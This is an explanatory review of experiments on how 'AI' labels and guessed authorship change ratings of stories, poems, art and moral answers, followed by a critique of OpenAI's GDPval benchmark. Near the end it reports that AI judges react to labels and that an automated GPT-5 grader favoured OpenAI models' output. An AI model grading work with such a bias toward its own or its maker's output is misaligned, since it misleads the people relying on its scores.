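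The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They estimated 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 minutes for Claude, and readers who gave higher estimates enjoyed the story more. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their original 300 participants for misremembering the author line they had just seen. Readers outside an experiment will overlook labels too, so their ratings may change less than experiments with attentive participants suggest.

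Older evidence on jokes is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI labels generally lower ratings. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* (Bower and Steyvers, 2021), 83 people rated sixty human-written jokes from Reddit on a scale from 0 to 5. Each person saw half of the jokes labelled as human and half as AI. The average rating was 2.83 for jokes labelled as human and 2.77 for those labelled as AI, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers' statistical test favoured no effect over a real one.

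Participants in that experiment also rated twenty jokes by GPT-2, an early language model, and gave them an average of only 1.42. Compared with those, a good joke labelled "AI" may have seemed impressive for a machine. Bower and Steyvers themselves suggest that people drop a weak prejudice once they see good work labelled "AI".

The effect of an AI label may also depend on the kind of writing. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Messingschlager and Appel (2024) in which an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day but had a smaller effect on science fiction.

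### Lower ratings without lower payment

Readers can rate a story without giving anything up, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) also measured what people would give up to finish one. GPT-4 wrote a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half were then told that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest were left to believe it was Brown's.

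The researchers stopped everyone halfway through and asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would pay, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the ending. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read on. These rules give people no reason to understate or exaggerate what the ending is worth to them.

Readers who believed that ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. The time they were willing to work differed by 0.04 minutes, and they spent about the same time reading. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for a story written by a human. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much money.

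The result suggests that low ratings overstate how much readers will avoid AI writing, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect on payment. Participants whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the same relationship holds for the label, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should reduce offers by 0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents, or about 7% of the average offer. That is smaller than the margin of error of around 2 cents implied by the reported figures. Raj and colleagues also found no significant effect when they asked 864 people whether they would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text.

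Stopping readers halfway also leaves out the decision to start reading, which a label on a book cover would affect. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. But the two groups contained different books, so quality or marketing could explain the gap.

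Label effects on ratings can be compared across these experiments by expressing them in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Material | Drop under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | Poems | 0.51 |
| Abel and Johnson | One story | 0.28 |
| Raj and colleagues, earliest experiment | Poems | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Two very short stories | 0.14, not significant |
| Bower and Steyvers | Sixty jokes | 0.05, not significant |

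Labels also differ in which human they name. Abel and Johnson's alternative to ChatGPT was an acclaimed author with a biography, while Todasco and Cesare's was "J. Taylor", an unknown name. Part of the apparent penalty for AI may therefore be a bonus for a respected name. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much this matters, but a study could test it by crediting the same story to an unknown writer, a famous one and an AI.

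### When both labels appear together

Through a contrast effect, an AI label on one work can also raise the ratings of a human-labelled work shown after it. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, showed 405 people the same two paintings in the same order and varied only the labels. When the second painting was labelled as human work, people rated its aesthetic qualities higher if the first was labelled as AI work than if the first was also labelled as human work. In a repeat with 789 people, the same change to the first label made the second painting seem more creative.

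The researchers' other experiments suggest that mixing AI and human labels also widens the range of ratings that the AI label lowers. In one experiment, 119 people each rated 28 images, half labelled as AI work and half as human work, and gave the AI-labelled ones lower scores on everything from skill to brightness. In a version with 415 people that never showed the two labels together, the AI label still lowered ratings of skill and price, but many of the other differences disappeared.

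In the experiment with mixed labels, the average gap was only 0.18 points, which gave an overall effect of d = 0.51. The figure for Porter and Machery's poems was the same, but the two aren't comparable. Horton and colleagues divided the average gap by how much that gap varied from person to person. This removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, so it can produce a larger d from the same change in scores.

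In any open-label pairwise comparison, including those with Queneau's exercises and the crisis-line responders' replies, raters see both labels at once, so the contrast between them matters. Such a test is a fair guide to how someone would choose between two labeled books side by side, but it probably exaggerates how much the label would bother a reader who comes across a single AI story online.

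### Label effects in AI judges

AI models, which developers increasingly use to score writing, can also react to labels. Haverals and Martin gave thirteen models the same pairs that their human participants had seen. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with reversed labels. The 34.3-point gap between the two labeled conditions was two and a half times the gap for humans, and every model showed a larger label effect than the human average.

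The models' swing was about as large when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited "an award-winning AI" and an unnamed human, so Queneau's fame does not explain the result. In another experiment, fourteen models judged passages written by all fourteen, and the swing was 25.8 points.

The models also wrote short justifications, which often changed with the labels. GPT-4o mini praised the imaginative setting of Queneau's science-fiction version when it was correctly labeled, but called the same version less grounded in the genre when it was labeled as AI-written. The models wrote these justifications after choosing, so the justifications may not reveal what caused the choice. But they do show that a plausible reason from an AI judge does little to rule out a label effect.

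Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this preference from human writing and from training that rewards agreement with people. Their experiments did not test that explanation, and the models they used date from mid-2025 or earlier. Not every study finds a gap between people and models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which a note about AI assistance slightly lowered ratings of a news article, by a similar amount for human readers and two language models.

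Leysen and colleagues ran their own experiment with newer models and a task with practical consequences. In October and November 2026, six AI reviewers rated 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI, and the researchers changed only this statement.

| Statement | Change in rating compared with "no AI" |
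|---|---|
| AI helped with writing, code or research | −0.07 to +0.13, never significant |
| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments | −0.48 to +0.03, significant for three of the six reviewers |
| AI did all the work | −4.12 to −0.22, significant for all six |

The largest drop came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lowered its ratings by 4.12 points when asked only for a score and by 0.51 when it wrote a review first. The statement that AI did the entire paper was also the only one about AI use that didn't include the authors taking responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the penalty for those papers.

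A half-point drop in a rating can get a paper rejected if it falls near a conference's acceptance cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and switched one accepted paper at a time to the statement about an AI agent. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the switch led to rejection 8 to 18 percentage points more often than asking the same reviewer to rate the paper again. A claim that AI "beats" people has a similar cut-off at 50%, so a shift of seven or eight points was enough to turn GPT-4's win over Queneau into a tie.

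### Is the label effect a bias?

Haverals and Martin call the label effect a bias. This is easy to defend for the question they asked, because whether a passage matches a style doesn't depend on who wrote it. Leysen and colleagues make a similar argument about scientific papers. They accept that a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran, but think the reviewer should then examine the evidence, code and data instead of deducting points. They add that peer reviewers don't mark a paper down for using data collected by a master's student.

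The argument is weaker when authorship is part of what readers are judging. An apology that the sender did not write is a worse apology, even if every word is the same. Nakano and colleagues' participants gave reasons like this for lowering their ratings, including a loss of sincerity and effort. Among Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% cared about writers' livelihoods, and neither reason involves a mistake about the text.

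A label can also serve as evidence of quality for a reader who is unsure of their own judgement. Such a reader might combine the two like this:

rating = *w* × own impression + (1 − *w*) × quality expected from that source

Suppose a reader expects human stories to score 6 and AI stories to score 5, and gives this expectation 20% of the weight and their own impression of the story 80%. Changing the label from human to AI then lowers the rating by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. This is sensible if the expectation is accurate. It was not accurate for Sears and Weisberg's six stories, because ChatGPT's stories scored higher on average, so readers were wrong to mark them down for this reason.

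Checking which ratings change can help tell these explanations apart. If people are responding reasonably to authorship, an AI label should lower their opinion of the author's skill or sincerity but not change how they describe the work. Horton and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they did not mix the labels. The AI label lowered ratings of a painting's skill and price, but not of how colourful or complex it was. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, likewise found no reliable difference between ratings of work people made with an AI and work they made with another person, though raters thought less of the creators who had used AI.

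Other results look more like bias. Abel and Johnson's readers called the same story more predictable when they believed ChatGPT had written it. Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge only objective quality and coherence, and the AI label lowered their ratings about as much as it lowered the ratings of participants judging artistry.

Source labels seem to change both how much raters value a work and how accurately they judge its qualities, often in the same experiment, and a single overall rating mixes the two effects. For example, someone can reasonably prefer a friend's clumsy condolence letter to a polished one from ChatGPT, but would be wrong to insist that the friend's letter had better grammar.

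## When raters are told nothing but guess the source

Raters who aren't told who made a work may still guess. A rater who decides that a story sounds like ChatGPT may mark it down much as if it had been labeled "AI", and the researchers will still report the rating as blind. How much this distorts a result depends on what the raters suspect, which varies a great deal between studies.

### Raters who assume that people wrote everything

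In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 students in an introductory philosophy course. Almost no participants suspected that AI had written any of them. They favoured GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. On average, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they did with the student.

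The researchers then asked who had written the passages, offering high-school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students or "some other source". Only seven people (2.5%) suggested an AI. Because AI was not on the list, some participants may have vaguely suspected one without typing it in, but few can have been sure.

These participants in effect read both passages with a "human" label. Beliefs about the source therefore favoured neither side, which makes the experiment a good measure of which texts people preferred. It doesn't predict how people would judge moral advice they knew came from a chatbot. The participants also reported using chatbots rarely, and a panel of regular users would probably be more suspicious.

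### Raters who know that AI is involved

Aharoni and colleagues then told the same participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Averaged over the ten pairs, 71% of the answers were right, and 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. These were the same passages they had already rated, so raters can be blind to the source while rating and then often identify it once somebody mentions AI.

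Most participants said that word choice and length had helped them guess the source. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the human ones. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may also have used quality as a clue, attributing the more impressive passage to the machine. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. If so, the same features may have both raised GPT-4's ratings and helped participants identify its passages.

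Telling raters that some of the work is by AI can also change how they read all of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people who believe that AI and human work are mixed put less trust in writing they suspect is AI-generated. Raters who have been told that half the stories are by AI also believe the two are mixed.

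For *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri collected answers to 60 scenarios, with reasons, from 30 people and two early versions of GPT-3.5. Another 153 people then read answers, said whether they agreed, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, earning a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, whose answers were often recognizable because they repeated the word "appropriate" from the question.

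The scenarios included ordinary choices, "impersonal" dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and "personal" dilemmas such as pushing somebody off a bridge to save the five. The table shows whose answers participants agreed with more and the size of the difference (Cohen's d).

| Scenario | By true source | By guessed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | Human (0.58) | Human (0.67) |
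| Impersonal dilemma | No clear difference | Human (0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | AI (0.49) | Human (0.50) |

In personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with answers written by the AI, but also more with answers they believed people had written. Both can be true if they thought people had written many of the AI answers they liked. However, the table combines the two models. The preference for AI answers was statistically significant only with the newer model, and the preference for supposedly human answers only with the older one, so the evidence that the same readers had both preferences is weaker than the combined figures suggest.

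Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found the same split more clearly with pictures. Their 201 participants rated their liking of AI images at an average of 59.2 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for human images, yet they liked an image less the more strongly they believed an AI had made it. They could not tell the two kinds apart and, if anything, thought the AI images slightly more likely to be human-made.

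### Raters who recognise AI writing

Some people are much better at guessing the source. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines alongside AI articles with the same headlines. In a test with 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, four people who never used chatbots, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI and about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than chance but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often wrote or edited with chatbots flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones. Across five such tests, the majority vote of these five people was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

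Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, particularly since the researchers recruited four of them to match one reader who had already scored almost perfectly. The majority verdict also hides individual failures. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the signs of AI writing and told it to avoid them. Individual figures matter more than the majority verdict for a rating study, because each person's suspicion affects their own scores.

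Inexperienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while frequent users of AI looked for specific words it often uses, such as "testament" and "crucial". One frequent user also noticed that the same names kept appearing, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah.

Later tests with readers chosen for other reasons have had mixed results:

- In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not reliably separate human from AI writing.
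- Clinicians in *Confidence without consensus?* (2026) correctly identified 62% of human-written urology abstracts and 49% of AI ones. For abstracts by Claude, the figure was 40%.
- Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* recognised 96% of the specialists' answers and 70% of the chatbots', or 83% overall.

Raters who know the subject evidently can't always spot AI, and the same kind of rater may succeed with one set of texts and fail with another. Each study therefore has to measure how often its own raters suspect that a text is AI. If the retina readers had also rated the answers for quality, their ratings wouldn't really have been blind, even though nobody had told them the source.

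AI judges may be the hardest to blind. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models now match specialised software at detecting AI prose. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could also name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models were asked directly about the source, so the result doesn't prove that they use this knowledge when asked only for a score. But AI judges reacted more strongly than people to the labels on Queneau's exercises, so it is risky to assume they ignore it.

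### The blinding index

Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who work out that they are taking a placebo may report less improvement. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) complains that most trials never check whether the blinding worked. Those that do can ask people to guess their treatment and calculate Bang's blinding index:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all guesses

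The index is the share of answers that are right guesses minus the share that are wrong guesses. "Don't know" answers count only in the total. The index is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if every answer is wrong. Porter and Machery's poetry readers, who guessed right 46.6% of the time, score 0.466 − 0.534 = −0.07. A panel with 90% accuracy scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

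| Panel | Correct guesses | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery's poetry readers | 46.6% | −0.07 |
| Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 52% | 0.04 |
| Garcia and colleagues, older model | 64% | 0.28 |
| Garcia and colleagues, newer model | 71% | 0.42 |
| Aharoni and colleagues, after hearing about AI | 71% | 0.42 |
| Retina readers | 83% | 0.66 |
| Russell and colleagues, frequent users, first test | 95% | 0.89 |

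A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, gives 0.30 as the usual upper limit for successful blinding. That corresponds to 65% accuracy when everyone has to guess.

The index can be added to the formulas for labelled pairs in the previous section, where *t* is what the AI's text adds to its win share and *l* is what a label adds or takes away. Suppose that a guess affects a rater's choice as much as a printed label would. Correct guesses then cost the AI *l* points, incorrect ones gain it *l* points, and raters with no idea have no effect, so:

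AI win share = 50 + *t* − *l* × index

For GPT-4 against Queneau, *t* was about 4.7 and *l* about 6.9. A panel with an index of −0.07 would choose GPT-4 about 55% of the time, and a panel with an index of 0.80 about 49%. Both tests would count as blind and use the same texts, but only the first would show a preference for GPT-4. The true difference would probably be smaller, because a hesitant guess should affect raters less than a printed label.

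Raters can have beliefs about the source even when the index is near zero. If they assume that people made everything, they are right about every human work and wrong about every AI one, so the indexes are 1 and −1, which average 0. Trials therefore calculate the index separately for each treatment group. Among Porter and Machery's readers who rated poems without being told the source, 61% of judgements of AI poems and 55% of judgements of human poems were "human". The separate indexes are −0.22 and 0.10, so these readers leaned towards "human" for both groups of poems, and more so for ChatGPT's.

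### Does liking cause the belief, or the belief the liking?

The win-share formula also assumes that raters' guesses don't depend on how much they like a work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows that liking and guessing are closely linked. It analyses a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI. The median participant got 60% right. Participants then named their favourite picture.

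Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had judged its source, 76.6% thought a human had made it. Other participants thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to participants overall, Chen and colleagues put the difference at 22.1 percentage points. The difference appeared for all 50 pictures.

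The difference was just as large for AI pictures as for human ones, and for people who had seen none of the pictures before, so a love of famous paintings they recognised probably doesn't explain it. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a human had made it. These were readers of one blog judging pictures chosen to be difficult, so the exact figures may not apply to other people or ordinary online images.

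Chen and colleagues found the same link in the ratings of the 230 readers in Porter and Machery's study who were told nothing about the source. These readers rated each poem before guessing whether a human or an AI had written it, and they rated poems they guessed were human 0.89 points higher than poems they guessed were AI. The label effect in the other two groups was 0.81 points.

The two numbers are so close that it is tempting to conclude that a guess works just like a label. But a gap of 0.89 could arise in other ways, which Chen and colleagues set out:

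- **Belief changes liking.** People enjoy a work more because they think a person made it.
- **Liking changes belief.** People who are moved by a work take this as evidence that a person made it.
- **Something else changes both.** A picture may seem full of intention, for example, which makes it more enjoyable and more human.
- **People want to be consistent.** Having praised a poem, they are reluctant to attribute it to a machine.

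The data give some support to each of the first two explanations. The link was strongest among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points), as we would expect if suspicion spoiled their enjoyment. It was still 16.6 points among those who liked AI art most, who had less reason to mark a picture down for being AI. Some participants also said they answered "human" because of beauty or emotion, which is the second explanation.

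The order of the questions can't show whether raters' guesses about the source affect their scores. Porter and Machery's readers gave their rating before they were asked about the source, but someone can suspect ChatGPT by the second line and give a low score because of it. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 65 people that randomised the order of the two questions for images and found that it made no difference.

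Experiments with random labels have already shown that belief about who made a work can change how much people like it. Researchers still need to test whether liking changes belief, by altering people's enjoyment while keeping the work the same and then asking them who made it. Chen and colleagues suggest giving people a pleasant feeling from something other than the work and drawing their attention to where it came from. If people normally treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, they should rely on it less once they realise that some of it came from elsewhere, such as music playing in the room.

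### Why sorting ratings by guessed source doesn't help

A researcher who has collected guesses might try to correct for them by comparing AI and human ratings among raters who made the same guess, or by dropping the raters who spotted the AI. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose AI and human stories are equally good, with half of each scoring 7 and half scoring 4. Beliefs about the source don't affect the scores, but readers guess "human" more often when they like a story, for 80% of the 7s and 30% of the 4s.

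Stories that readers call human then average 6.2, and stories they call AI average 4.7. A researcher could easily report a bias against AI of 1.5 points, though none exists. If the researcher instead removes every case in which a reader correctly identified an AI story, the AI stories that remain are mostly the ones readers liked. They average 6.2, while the full set of human stories averages 5.5, so the AI stories appear better even though the two full sets have the same average.

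The same problem affects the Czech poetry study, in which readers gave much higher ratings to stanzas they believed a human had written. Adjusting statistically for the guess doesn't solve it, because the guess may partly result from the rating. Researchers can use guesses to check how well a test was blinded, but not to work out what the ratings would have been if the blinding had worked.

### Random labels and editing

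Assigning labels at random avoids this problem because a reader's reaction to the text can't affect which source they are told. But this works only if readers believe the labels. A frequent chatbot user may recognise a ChatGPT story and ignore the human author's name above it. Researchers can ask afterwards whether readers believed the label, but excluding those who didn't would bring back the selection problem if readers are more likely to doubt a human label on a story they disliked.

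Another approach is to edit out the features that reveal the source. Aharoni and colleagues corrected grammar in both the human and AI passages, removed phrases such as "in my opinion" and asked GPT-4 to keep its answers short. These changes take little effort and are fair, but participants still identified the source of 71% of the passages once they knew AI had written some of them.

Heavier editing hides the source better but can alter the quality that raters are supposed to judge. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and include typing errors. Another 77 people guessed the source less accurately than before, and were right less than 60% of the time on personal dilemmas. They also no longer tended to prefer the AI's answers on those dilemmas. The original preference may have depended on the polish that the editing removed, or the rewriting may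 have made good answers worse. Participants still agreed less with answers they believed were by AI, so the editing didn't remove the effect of suspecting AI.

Removing an AI's style may not be enough to hide the source from raters. Fine-tuning can hide AI prose from detection software, but *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories also differ from human ones in their narrative choices. A program that used only those choices kept more than 97% of the detection performance of one that could also use style. Hiding that difference would require changing what happens in the story and how it unfolds. Raters would then be judging the rewritten story, so a magazine deciding whether to print a model's unedited work would learn little from their ratings.

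## Blind comparison with professionals' work: the GDPval test

Many of the experiments so far used students or volunteers as the human writers and members of the public as raters. GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, uses experienced professionals in both roles. It is the most prominent test comparing AI models with people on the documents, spreadsheets and presentations that people produce in ordinary paid work.

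### How the test works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and concierges. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer.

They then recruited people from each occupation who had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Fewer than one applicant in ten was selected. These professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product, called the deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn written steps and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to taking reservations.

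Each task was checked by at least three reviewers and revised in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional an average of about seven hours each. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this public set.

The graders are other professionals from the same occupation. They read the request and files, then rank two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

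### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's main score is the percentage of comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model in the original paper was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses GPT-5.2's score, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the April 2026 figures.

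| Model | Score published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Right after giving the 47.6% figure, Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the professionals "in just over half the tasks". The two figures conflict unless they are based on different units, such as single comparisons for one and whole tasks for the other.

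In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the wins-or-ties score with ratings from another company's version of the test. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. The missing score matters because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called that launch the start of an "AGI era", and GDPval is OpenAI's most direct test of its charter's definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 84.9% applies to GPT-5.5 and doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the leading models of November 2026, would score.

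### Counting ties as successes

Suppose that a model wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 50. Its wins-or-ties score is 50%, which looks like an even match, but the professionals won 50 times and the model only 35. By the same rule the professionals score 65%. The two scores add up to 115% because both sides get full credit for every tie. Splitting the ties corrects this:

parity score = wins + (ties ÷ 2)

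With ties split evenly, the model gets 35 + 7.5 = 42.5% and the professionals get 57.5%, and an even match would be 50%. OpenAI's scale counts every tie in the model's favor, so an even match with 15 ties in every 100 comparisons would score 42.5 + 15 = 57.5%. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, which reports a top score of roughly 74%, places the "parity line" for wins plus ties at 50%.

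Ties matter most when the score is a little above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons, and the professionals were ahead regardless of the number of ties. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it would be ahead of the professionals unless more than 69.8% were ties, which is very unlikely.

Reporting wins and ties separately avoids the problem. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the public GDPval leaderboard gives figures both for wins alone and for wins plus ties, and Epoch's chart shows wins alone by default. People can easily miss the distinction when they repeat a score. Arora, for instance, calls GPT-5.2's 70.9% a "win rate against industry professionals", although that figure includes ties.

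### One professional per task

GDPval compares a model's output with a single deliverable by the professional who wrote the task, not with the best of several professionals' attempts. As with the best of twenty amateur stories, a model that equalled a typical professional would lose most comparisons with the best of three. A high GDPval score is therefore evidence of how a model compares with experienced individuals, but little evidence of how it compares with the best people in an occupation or with a team that checks its own work.

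The human professional also has an advantage, having based the request on a real piece of work and knowing what a good answer should contain. A second professional who saw only the written request might misread it or emphasise the wrong point, as a model might. Reviewers reduced this advantage by checking that another member of the occupation could complete the task from the material provided, but that person would still lack the first professional's knowledge of what the request was for.

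To measure the advantage, researchers would need to have other professionals do the same tasks and compare their work with the original professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such baseline. If the second group had a parity score of 40% against the first, a model with 45% would be outperforming a typical qualified colleague while appearing to fall short of "experts". If the second group scored 50%, the usual reading of the model's result would be right. A baseline would also show how often graders judge two competent people's work to be a tie.

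Models can get extra attempts too. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues left the professionals' deliverables unchanged but had GPT-5 produce four versions of its own and another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. They also wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its files thoroughly, and they credit this prompt with raising the win rate by five percentage points.

### How often graders agree

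For each comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues record 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then:

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Agreement between two graders is scored as 0% if they choose opposite winners and 50% if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement between human graders averaged 71%.

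Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two graders chose at random in the proportions of the invented example (35% wins, 15% ties and 50% losses), their average agreement would be 52%. The human graders' 71% is about 40% of the way from that to perfect agreement. The real chance level varies between models, and agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

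Experts also disagreed about GPT-5's losses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge a sample of deliverables that had lost to the human's, and in about 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better. Adding these cases to GPT-5's wins would be wrong, because nobody re-examined the wins, and second opinions would have overturned some of those too.

As with stories, precision depends heavily on the number of tasks. The 95% margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be about 2 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and about 7 points if all nine comparisons on each task came out the same way. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so a two-point gap like the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 may well be due to chance.

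### File formats and recognisable styles

The same model can look like a professional's equal in one file format and far worse in another. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates from a chart in the paper:

| Format of the deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| PDF | 46% | not given |
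| PowerPoint | 48% | not given |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

Neat layout and strong visuals probably influence graders even when the content is no better, according to The Decoder. Claude's results fit this explanation, since Patwardhan and colleagues found it especially good at formatting and slide layout. GPT-5's results fit less well. It lost mainly because of formatting errors, including stray black squares in over half of its PDFs, yet it did better on spreadsheets than on plain text.

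Alternatively, the plain-text tasks may have been harder for AI. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that these tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving graders the same content with plain and with polished formatting. Even if layout affected the grades, it would still be a legitimate part of quality, because a client who orders a presentation is paying for the slides as well as the facts on them.

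The overall score depends on the mix of file formats. PDFs, spreadsheets and "other" files make up more than 80% of the deliverables. If half the tasks had required plain text and half PDFs, Claude Opus 4.1 would have scored about 30%.

The blinding was also incomplete. The researchers removed model names from filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Black squares or a missing attachment could also have revealed that work came from an AI. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report asking graders to guess the source, so nobody can calculate a blinding index for the test. Since AI labels lowered ratings in most of the experiments that found an effect, the models probably won less often when graders recognized their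 work, but professionals judging office documents may not react as readers of fiction do.

### Automated graders and ratings between models

Grading one model with human experts takes roughly 2,000 hours or more of professional time, so OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Its agreement with human graders was 66%, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as "only 5% below" the agreement between humans. The gap looks larger when measured against chance. If chance agreement is 52%, as in the example, humans were 19 points above it and the automated grader was 14 points above it.

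The automated grader agreed least with human graders when it judged capable OpenAI models, and the researchers link this to earlier evidence that AI models favour their own output. Technical limitations also kept it from grading 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 came from human graders. OpenAI did not say in the GPT-5.5 announcement who or what graded the April 2026 results. If an OpenAI model graded them, favouritism could account for some of GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

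The ratings that OpenAI published in July come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, models work on the 220 public tasks with a web browser and a command line, and the firm converts blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, which rate models by their results against each other. On the second version of this test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748, Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494.

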